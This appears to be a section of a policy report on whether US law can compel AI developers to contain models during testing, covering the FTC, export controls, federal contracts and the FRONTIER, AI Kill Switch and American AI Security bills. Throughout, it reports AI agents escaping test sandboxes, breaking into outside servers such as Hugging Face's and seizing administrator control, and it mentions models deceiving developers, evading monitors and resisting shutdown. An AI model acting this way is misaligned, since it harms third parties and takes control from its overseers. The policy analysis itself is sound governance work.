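The accord has no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. The News International notes that the original text had no firm deadlines and left the consequences of non-compliance unclear. The December statement added deadlines, but the passages quoted in the press include no consequences for missing them.

A company that failed to keep its promises might still face consequences. It would annoy the White House, which has already used export controls against one developer. Its directors would have to explain the failure, at least to one another, and Congress could ask about it. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) expects the new Congress to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how developers test their models. The firm advises companies to make sure their voluntary commitments match what they tell lawmakers and regulators.

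A company that broke its promise could also be violating the law if it misled customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. This applies even to claims a company had no duty to make. In 2014, the FTC settled with twelve companies that had falsely claimed current certification under a voluntary privacy framework between the United States and the European Union.

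Such a case would be harder to bring over most of the accord. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, had signed it, and in February one of its agents escapes from a test and enters a supplier's server. The developer had promised to prevent this, but a promise about the future isn't deceptive just because it is broken. The FTC would probably have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it misled people about its precautions. If the board committee had also failed to meet in January, the company could say it had only promised to aim for that date.

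Now suppose the company's sales page says an independent auditor has checked its test environments, when the auditor has not started work. That is a false statement about the present, and a bank deciding whether to buy Heron might well rely on it. The accord would matter here mainly because it encourages companies to make claims about such audits, which the FTC can check against the facts.

The FTC would also have to show that the promise was meant for customers and not only for the president. That is easier because the signatories wrote in the accord about building trust "with customers and the public", and Zuckerberg posted that the controls should give people more confidence in the technology. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are publicly traded, so false statements about their safety controls could also mislead investors and lead to claims under securities law.

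Even if the FTC won a case, it generally could not fine a developer for a first deception under Section 5. It could obtain an order and seek penalties if the developer later violated it. The order might require better containment, but it would bind only that developer. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws, some of which allow fines for a first violation.

The people who would decide whether to bring a federal case belong to an administration that chose self-regulation. Ferguson runs the FTC, which is already investigating AI companies, and also sits on the task force. The planned enforcement committee could make him more willing to act, or it could give the White House more say over which cases he brings. Enforcement could also discourage companies from making promises. WilmerHale already tells companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments,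 and a developer that had promised nothing would be safe from this kind of claim.

### The case for letting companies police themselves

The administration's main argument, made by Trump, is that regulation would slow American companies in their competition with Chinese ones. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Kupor said on television in October that rival countries would keep advancing even if the United States slowed down.

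Speed is a better argument for the accord. The last of the December milestones falls 124 days after the signing, little more than half the time an ordinary regulation can spend in review and waiting periods. Companies can also revise their own standards within weeks when agents find a new way to escape containment. Meta, which had no testing agreement with CAISI in May, has since accepted an outside auditor without waiting for Congress.

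But the companies have made voluntary promises before. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would have their systems tested internally and externally before release. Three years later, models from those four companies broke into outside systems during tests. The 2023 promises did not cover containment, so the companies may have kept them. The break-ins show that a company can test its models as promised and still harm outsiders, and that nobody outside the companies was responsible for noticing this gap.

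Under the accord, the auditors would do that job, but Kupor does not seem to think they are enough. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". His approach would bring the accord closer to supervised self-regulation. But officials would need a right to see the auditors' findings, which the companies have not promised in the accord.

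Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has pointed to finance as a model. He told The Wall Street Journal that regulators such as the SEC and the Federal Reserve had developed risk models with the industry, according to El Cronista. The accord resembles the way public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. But federal law has required those checks since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and a public board inspects the auditors. The comparison supports Clayton's view that industry should help design the controls, though the financial regulators he cites can also punish a company that ignores them.

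## Could a federal agency impose containment rules without a new law?

A federal agency probably could not impose containment rules on every developer without a new law. Existing laws let agencies demand information about a test, control who has access to the model, sue over the harm it causes or refuse to buy from the company. But Congress wrote none of these laws with containment in mind, so an agency would have to persuade a court that one of them covers it. That has been harder since 2024, when the Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency.

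### Compelled reporting under the Defense Production Act

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act's power to collect information from industry. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make AI developers share vital information, including their safety tests, as Boak reported when the deadline arrived. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, starting when they were planning the training. They also had to describe the physical and digital security around training, but their safety tests did not yet have to meet a common standard.

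In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. BIS accepted comments until October but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Trump revoked the order but could not repeal the act, so a president could bring back a similar duty. That duty could cover much more of a company's work than the August testing framework does. BIS could ask about prototypes that the company never means to release, including how staff isolate them and whether any agents have escaped. If BIS had required quarterly reports on escapes, Google might have had to tell Commerce over the summer about its May break-ins.

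But a power to collect information would not let BIS order a company to fix a bad sandbox. The act's better-known powers let the president put defence contracts ahead of other orders and allocate scarce materials. A court would probably be sceptical of using them to set the terms of a software test. Congress must also renew the act periodically. In 2018 it set most of the act's powers to expire on 30 September 2025, so any new rule would depend on a later extension.

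### How Washington held back two models in June

In June 2026, the government went beyond reporting and restricted access to models from two companies within two weeks, through a legal order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI.

Commerce's 12 June order to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It does not publish them, and broader public restrictions often follow. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the government acted after an Amazon researcher reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem minor and said that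 other companies' models shared it.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that covers an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm finds some factual support for the second ground, given the models' reported capabilities, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

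The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that using software on someone else's server is not an export if no software or technology is transferred. A pending bill would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

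On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. It ended the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a BIS evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks."

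The OpenAI restriction also began on 26 June. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most powerful model, to about 20 partners approved by the US government (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request. Accounts of the launch do not mention a statute or a formal order. Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, calls the request a "directive" and reports that officials would approve customers case by case. Whether it was a request or a directive may have mattered little to OpenAI, which had just seen Commerce force a competitor to switch off two models. OpenAI complied but objected to making the arrangement permanent because it kept useful tools from developers and businesses, according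 to Telegraph India's *Sol searching*. It released the model to the public on 9 July.

Controlling who can use a model does not contain it. *Thinking Outside the Box*, by aicentral, recounts that OpenAI's monitoring alert about its ExploitGym tests came on 27 June, the day after the restricted launch, and that Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July. Officials were deciding which customers could use Sol while OpenAI was running hacking tests on its own machines, and even a total ban on customer access would not have stopped those tests.

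The Anthropic order came a little closer to regulating the company's own work because it covered foreign staff. But it would have allowed an American engineer to run Mythos 5 in a sandbox with an open internet connection.

### Could export law reach a test?

Export controls apply only if something is exported, and nothing obviously leaves the country when American staff test a model on American machines. If an agent breaks into a foreign server, it sends commands there, but the model's weights stay where they were. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) asks whether the export of an online model is its weights, each use of it or the capability itself, and finds that the regulations fit online models awkwardly. Even if each use counts as an export, the victim of a break-in does not get to use the model. Commerce would have a better case if an agent copied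 its own weights to a machine abroad, but by then containment would already have failed.

Export rules on foreign employees offer a more promising route. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", and most large AI developers employ foreign engineers. If Commerce required a licence before any foreign national could work on models like Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, it could grant the licence on condition that the company tests Heron only in a sandbox that meets federal requirements. The condition could apply months before release, and Heron's developer would have to meet it, keep foreign staff off the model or risk penalties under the export statute.

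The Biden administration used licensing in a related way in January 2025, when BIS created a control on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) explains that one aim was to keep weights stored abroad under strict security, and that BIS was to consider the recipient's security commitments when reviewing license applications. Those conditions protected weights from theft, which is a familiar purpose of export control. A condition meant to keep an American model from attacking an American company would be harder to defend on the same grounds. A developer without foreign staff or customers could also avoid such a condition.

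The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Commerce would have to create a new control before it could attach containment terms to a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish one in a holding category for newly controlled items, which would at least show other developers what worries the government.

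Just Security points out that without a public standard, Commerce may have to keep sending private letters to individual companies. Hoefer accepts that governments often begin this way with a fast-moving technology, but he worries that each decision becomes a precedent, until the precedents work like a rule that nobody outside the government had a chance to comment on. Reddie mentions two other sources of authority, the arms export regulations and the president's emergency economic powers. Both deal mainly with foreign buyers and foreign threats, so applying them to a domestic test raises the same difficulty.

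### The FTC and unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission can act even when nothing is exported. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets it sue over unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, and an unfairness case does not depend on what the company has said. The commission must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

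Some of the 2026 break-ins seem to meet parts of this legal test, since the victims could not avoid a safety evaluation they knew nothing about. Whether the benefits outweigh the harm would be more disputed, because hacking evaluations help developers find dangerous abilities before criminals use them. The FTC could reply that the evaluations would be almost as useful with better isolation. It would also have to identify the injured consumers. Hugging Face is a business, but the FTC has treated small businesses as consumers, and a breach can also harm a company's customers. A case against Google would be even harder to make if, as the company claims, its models did no damage.

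An FTC spokesperson confirmed on 30 September that the commission was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say whether it had found a violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In October the FTC sent both companies civil subpoenas, which Axios first reported. The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* describes demands of more than 50 pages each for records on safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. It says the FTC is asking whether the companies took reasonable precautions against unauthorised actions during testing and plans to question executives under oath. These are the most direct questions about containment that a federal body with enforcement powers has put to developers.

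The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable for the harm if an AI agent they instruct during a cybersecurity test hacks someone. The commission could model such a case on its data security work. In 2015 a federal appeals court let it sue the hotel company Wyndham for failing to protect customers' data, even though no FTC regulation listed the security measures Wyndham should have used.

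Another appeals court limited that approach in 2018. It threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a reasonable data security programme, because the order did not specify what LabMD had to do. An order requiring OpenAI to "contain its models reasonably" could fail for the same reason. The FTC would do better to list specific duties, such as checking every route to the internet before a run, and could take many of them from the October practices. Such an order would be binding and cover the company's own tests, but it would apply only to the developer named in it.

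The FTC can also write industry-wide rules. A trade regulation rule on containment would carry civil penalties for a first violation, which Section 5 alone generally does not. But Congress made the procedure for such rules slower than ordinary rulemaking. The commission has to publish an advance notice before the proposal, show that the unfair practice is widespread and hold a hearing if interested parties ask for one. The process usually takes years. Similar failures at four developers might help show that poor containment is widespread, but the commission could not finish a rule by the end of December.

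### Conditions on federal purchases

The government can also refuse to buy from companies that test carelessly. It already attaches similar conditions to its contracts. A July 2025 executive order told agencies to require AI vendors to follow the administration's principles against ideological bias. The Pentagon requires many contractors to meet cybersecurity standards on their own networks, and some need an outside assessment before they can win a contract. A containment clause could similarly require vendors to isolate hacking tests and report escapes.

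A containment clause in federal contracts would have to cover all of a company's tests of frontier models, because the model that escapes may be one the government never buys. Several leading developers sell to federal agencies, so using the same clause across agencies could reach a large part of the industry. A company that falsely certified compliance could face heavy damages under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. But the clause would bind only developers that sell to the government, and a developer could avoid it by giving up those sales.

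The federal government has used its position as a customer against an AI developer before. Just Security notes that the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026. The designation made some observers wonder whether Commerce's June order also targeted the company rather than a danger common to many models. A containment clause would be more credible if every vendor had to accept the same terms.

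Contracts are exempt from the ordinary rulemaking procedure, but a separate statute generally requires the government to seek public comment before changing its purchasing rules. An agency can waive that requirement in urgent cases, and it can negotiate a clause in a single contract much faster. The Pentagon announced its cybersecurity programme in 2019, and the rule that put it into contracts came in November 2025.

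### Twenty-seven days

Even a final rule published on 4 December 2026 would take effect after the end of the year, because the ordinary wait is 30 days and only 27 remained. The table gives the earliest dates for three starting points, assuming the usual review times, a 60-day comment period, and no time for drafting or answering comments.

| What the agency does on 4 December | What still has to happen | Earliest effective date |
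|---|---|---|
| Publishes a final rule | 30-day wait | 3 January 2027 |
| Publishes a proposal | 60 days of comments, 30-day wait | 4 March 2027 |
| Sends a draft proposal to the White House for review | 90-day review, 60 days of comments, 45-day review, 30-day wait | 17 July 2027 |

In the second case, the rule would be too late even with a shorter comment period of 30 days, because it could take effect on 2 February at the earliest.

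An agency can skip public comment and the 30-day wait if it has good cause, for example because they would be impracticable or against the public interest. It would then issue an interim final rule, which can take effect at once while the agency collects comments. The agency could cite the summer's breaches as good cause, but courts read the exception narrowly and are suspicious of an emergency that the agency has known about for months. By 4 December, more than four months had passed since OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face breach. A new and more serious escape would make the agency's argument stronger.

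Good cause only relaxes the procedure. It would not let NIST, which has no power to regulate developers, turn the October practices into law.

### How the chip rule took effect in four days

A federal rule can take effect within days of its release, as a Commerce Department rule on AI chips did in November 2026. Commerce released the interim final rule on 15 November, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule was filed for public inspection on 16 November and took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after companies had to start complying.

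The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries to rent advanced chips that they are not allowed to buy. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to such companies. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion.

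Commerce could act this fast because of an exemption in the export statute. U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) provides that, with limited exceptions, functions under the Export Control Reform Act are exempt from the main sections of the Administrative Procedure Act on rulemaking and judicial review. Commerce therefore doesn't have to ask for comments on an export rule, wait 30 days before it takes effect, or show good cause for skipping these steps. Companies also lose the usual route for challenging a rule in court, although they can still try to argue that Commerce has gone beyond the statute.

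The exemption applies only to Commerce's export controls. To tell every developer how to isolate a test inside the United States, the department would need authority from another law and would have to follow that law's procedure. The route through foreign employees might qualify for the exemption, which would let Commerce publish a new control on 15 December, attach containment terms to its licences and put the control into force the same day. Of the existing powers, this comes closest to producing a binding containment rule before 2027, but it is unclear how much domestic conduct a court would let the government regulate as an export.

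Commerce has shown some willingness to read the statute broadly. WilmerHale argues in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the chip rule appears to expand BIS's authority by regulating computing services as well as shipments of chips. BIS had supported a bill to give it that power. Still, the chip rule concerns foreign companies' access to American technology, which is much closer to the statute's purpose than an American laboratory's sandbox is.

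Agencies have one other fast route, the Administrative Procedure Act's exemption of "foreign affairs functions" from notice and comment. In March 2025, the State Department declared that all agency efforts to control international trade are such functions. In Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025), trade lawyers said that courts would ultimately decide whether the declaration holds. Even if courts accept it, it would not cover a test run entirely on American machines, because such a test is not international trade.

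### Signs of a proposal, and the deregulation orders

Public reporting up to early December shows no agency proposal for a federal containment rule. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Commerce's step on AI that month was the chip rule, and the containment-related work they describe was mainly in Congress. The White House task force did not discuss new rules at its first official meeting in October.

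An ordinary rule would usually appear in public records before it takes effect. The government's regulatory agenda, normally published twice a year, lists rules that agencies plan to write. The White House's regulatory office publishes a list of drafts under review, and the proposal appears in the Federal Register. These records are less useful for predicting an emergency rule or an export control, which can become public only days before it takes effect.

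The administration's deregulation orders would also discourage a new rule. In January 2025 Trump told agencies to identify at least ten regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. In February he told them to look for regulations that do not rest on the best reading of a statute, and opponents would probably say this of a containment rule under the Defense Production Act. Another February order brought independent agencies such as the FTC under White House regulatory review, so Ferguson could not issue a significant rule without that review.

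These orders don't rule out a containment regulation. The ten-for-one order exempts regulations on national security and foreign affairs, and agencies could classify a rule on containing models that can hack as a national security regulation. The president can also waive or change his own orders, which he could not do with a statute. While all three orders were in place, Commerce issued the chip rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

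## Which bills in Congress would bind developers, and do they cover containment?

Three House bills would put enforceable duties on frontier developers: the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the American AI Security Act. As introduced, none would require developers to isolate a model from outside systems during testing. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because a regulator could probably add that requirement, and in August one of its co-sponsors proposed writing containment into the bill. Press accounts up to early December 2026 report no committee vote on any of the three.

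### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face breach, but most of the work came earlier. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the bill turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into legislation.

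The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. (The printed version gives the figure as 10 × 26, or 260 operations, an error that will need correcting.) A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise this threshold but not lower it, so equally dangerous models could fall outside the act if developers learn to build them with less computing.

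The duties grow with the size of the company, measured over the previous three years.

| Tier | Size | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained a frontier model or begun to | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an auditor every year; register with Commerce; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
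| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough |

The four developers whose models broke into outside systems this year would probably all be in the top tier. Irregular would not be covered unless it trained a frontier model itself. But a developer would have to report a qualifying incident involving its model even if it happened on a contractor's machine.

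### What those developers would have to do

A risk framework is a document in which a company describes how it manages catastrophic risks. It must explain how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it assesses its models for such capabilities, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It must also cover how the company secures the model's weights and responds to incidents. The company must comply with its own framework and could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

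The auditor checks whether the company did what its framework promised, while the verifier judges whether those promises were adequate. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass its audit every year and still get a bad report from its verifier. Verifiers need a licence from Commerce and must show that they are independent of the AI industry. They have access to the developer's systems, staff and unredacted records, and they report at least every six months. Each report goes to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hold back a bad one.

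A developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to Commerce, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- someone gets, changes or takes a model's weights without authorisation
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

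The third item matters most for containment, but the bill does not define it. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal service on 5 July, and the company took the service back the same day. Without a definition, a lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had lost control of its models.

The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders that suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it until a final order followed. Final orders would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew them. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

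The Secretary may use this power only against an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Hugging Face did not suffer losses on that scale. But the definition covers possible harm as well as past harm, so Commerce could argue that hundreds of agents breaking into companies might cause $1 billion in damage next time. It would have to do so quickly, with whatever information the developer had given it.

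### From risk frameworks to a containment rule

The FRONTIER Act meets two of the three conditions for a federal containment rule, since it is federal and would bind developers under threat of penalty. It does not meet the third, which is to cover containment, because a framework could satisfy every item on the bill's list without mentioning how the company isolates its tests. The cybersecurity item concerns theft of model weights, and a sandbox that kept thieves out could still let agents reach the internet.

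But the bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to issue regulations on what every framework must contain, and these must cover the listed items "at a minimum." The Under Secretary could therefore add a requirement to isolate hacking tests and stop them after an escape. A developer might sue, arguing that an ordinary escape is too small to count as a catastrophic risk. The government would have a decent answer, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. The regulation would also have to go through notice and comment, and large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks.

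Companies could set binding limits before the government does. If OpenAI wrote its 30-minute limit for responding to severe alerts into its framework, missing it would violate federal law. That gives a careful developer a reason to promise less. The verifier is supposed to catch such evasions, but a very large developer would not need one until a year after Commerce had licensed the first verifier able to do the work.

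An emergency order could require containment directly. The bill lets the Secretary define a restriction by the safeguards present or absent, so an order could allow a laboratory to continue its hacking tests only inside an isolated network. The order would apply only to the named company and its affiliates, and only during an emergency.

### The August containment proposal and the November rewrite

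In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and an original co-sponsor of the bill, wanted to add language on model containment because of the Hugging Face breach. He also wanted a markup in September, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

The bill's structure makes such an amendment fairly easy. If containment were added to the items every framework must cover, the existing audits and daily penalties would apply to it without further drafting. Deciding what to require would be harder, since developers can't guarantee that no model will ever escape. The amendment would also have needed a markup, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no step after 23 July, when the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee.

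In November Trahan set out to rework the bill. According to Lau and colleagues' summary of a Politico report, her version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would also leave stricter state laws in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

The reported changes don't include a duty to contain models during tests. They also don't mention internal use by name, but audits of AI systems that build new models would cover part of it, because that work happens inside the company. The July text already requires regular reports on catastrophic risks from internal use and has the verifier assess them too, and nothing in the press account suggests that Trahan means to drop those duties. Wider incident reporting could cover smaller escapes, depending on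 the final wording.

### The case for the FRONTIER Act and its critics

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Obernolte and Trahan called the president's voluntary review an important step but noted that many people were asking whether the law could keep up. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road". His office said in a statement that the spending thresholds spare smaller companies the paperwork.

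Some people who worry about AI welcomed the bill. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), published days after the breach became public, called the bill's rules the most comprehensive and strongest yet offered at the federal level. It quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who considers the bill a "positive step" because it treats frontier AI as needing dedicated oversight.

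The most useful criticism comes from Fathom (2026), a supporter and nonprofit that has promoted the idea of independent verifiers. It wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early instead of waiting until a catastrophe is imminent. The bill's text supports this criticism. If a verifier recommends a fix, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The developer faces a penalty if it fails to answer or lies, but not if it answers honestly that it will not make the fix. The next strong measure is the emergency order, which would not apply to a bad sandbox as long as the damage it threatened stayed below a billion dollars.

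Developers have a different reason to worry, since the Secretary could halt a company's main product for up to 45 days before any judge looked at the evidence. The company would, however, get a hearing within 30 days of asking for one. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. After June's export-control letter, some companies might consider that limit a fair exchange for the risk of a temporary halt.

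### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. PolicyRisk lists the Lieu-Moran bill as H.R. 9917. It would direct CISA, acting for the Secretary of Homeland Security, to require companies to be able to stop their models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that offer a model to others through a hosted service or similar channel and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The computing used to develop the model must also have cost more than $100 million at market prices. CISA would revise both definitions every year. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it might argue that its models bring in less than $500 million a year.

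Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. CISA would have 90 days after enactment to turn these duties into rules.

If the Secretary determined, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident had occurred, the department could order a proportionate response. The options escalate from throttling, which means slowing the model or limiting its computing power, to disabling a capability, suspending the model and finally shutting it down. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records for investigators. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would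 fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower than this description because the Secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred. It is also broader, because it covers some incidents that need not have hurt anyone, such as a model resisting a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor.

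None of this applies to an incident during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing "in a controlled environment". On one reading, the exemption ends when an agent leaves that environment, so it would not cover an attack on Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could point out that each of its agents was working on a numbered task in a benchmark. The exemption makes much less sense for a model that gets out of a sandbox than for one that hides something inside it, since testers often try to provoke hiding and nobody would want a federal report each time.

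The posted text is dated 13 July, the last day of the break-in and eight days before the public learned of it, so the drafters probably did not have the case in mind. On 6 August, Lieu told CNBC that the bill had to pass in 2026 because advanced models were already making unauthorised hacks of other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The hacks that developers had disclosed by then came from tests, which his bill may exempt. To fix this, the drafters could specify in the definitions of both "covered incident" and "loss of control" that the exemption stops at the edge of the test environment.

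Lieu argues more broadly that officials have no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects, and that they should not have to invent a procedure during an emergency. According to aicentral, the sponsors cite the June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as examples and call export law an awkward tool for restricting models. The June episode supports their view, since Anthropic switched off two models for everyone to comply with an order about foreign nationals.

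The power to order a shutdown could also do harm, because hospitals, banks and utilities may come to depend on a model that a federal order could take away from all of them within hours. The bill accounts for this by directing CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and to consider letting users move to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The response has to be proportionate, but the Secretary doesn't have to show that a shutdown would do less harm than the incident. A shutdown order also wouldn't stop copies of a model that had already spread to machines the company doesn't control.

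### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the third bill on 10 November. It would make something like the August testing framework compulsory. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

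The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

If the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, submits it on 1 March 2027, the NSA has until 31 March to review it, or until 30 April if it extends the review. If the agency asks on 20 April for better safeguards against misuse, the company generally has to add them before release. The company can release Heron as it is if the agency has not finished by 30 April.

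That deadline protects developers from an endless review, which is a real risk with few specialists and a growing number of models. But the most complicated models take the longest to examine, so they would be the most likely to be released unreviewed. The extension helps only if 60 days are enough to finish examining them.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer supports mandatory testing because he believes voluntary testing is no substitute for national security oversight, according to MeriTalk. In a June statement from his office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he said the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". In November he added that outside testing firms can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

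An obvious objection to the bill is that it would make developers get a licence from an intelligence agency to publish software. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute already called the voluntary framework "de facto" licensing, and that objection would apply more strongly to the bill, because a company that ignored the NSA's recommendations could not lawfully deploy its model. The president's June order rules out mandatory preclearance under its own framework, so the bill also runs against the administration's stated policy.

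Like the August framework, the bill is weak on containment because its duty applies to release or deployment, not to the company's earlier tests. A requirement to hand over information on safety tests might alert the NSA to past escapes. But the bill as reported does not specify how to isolate tests, including those the NSA would run itself.

### Senate plans and smaller House bills

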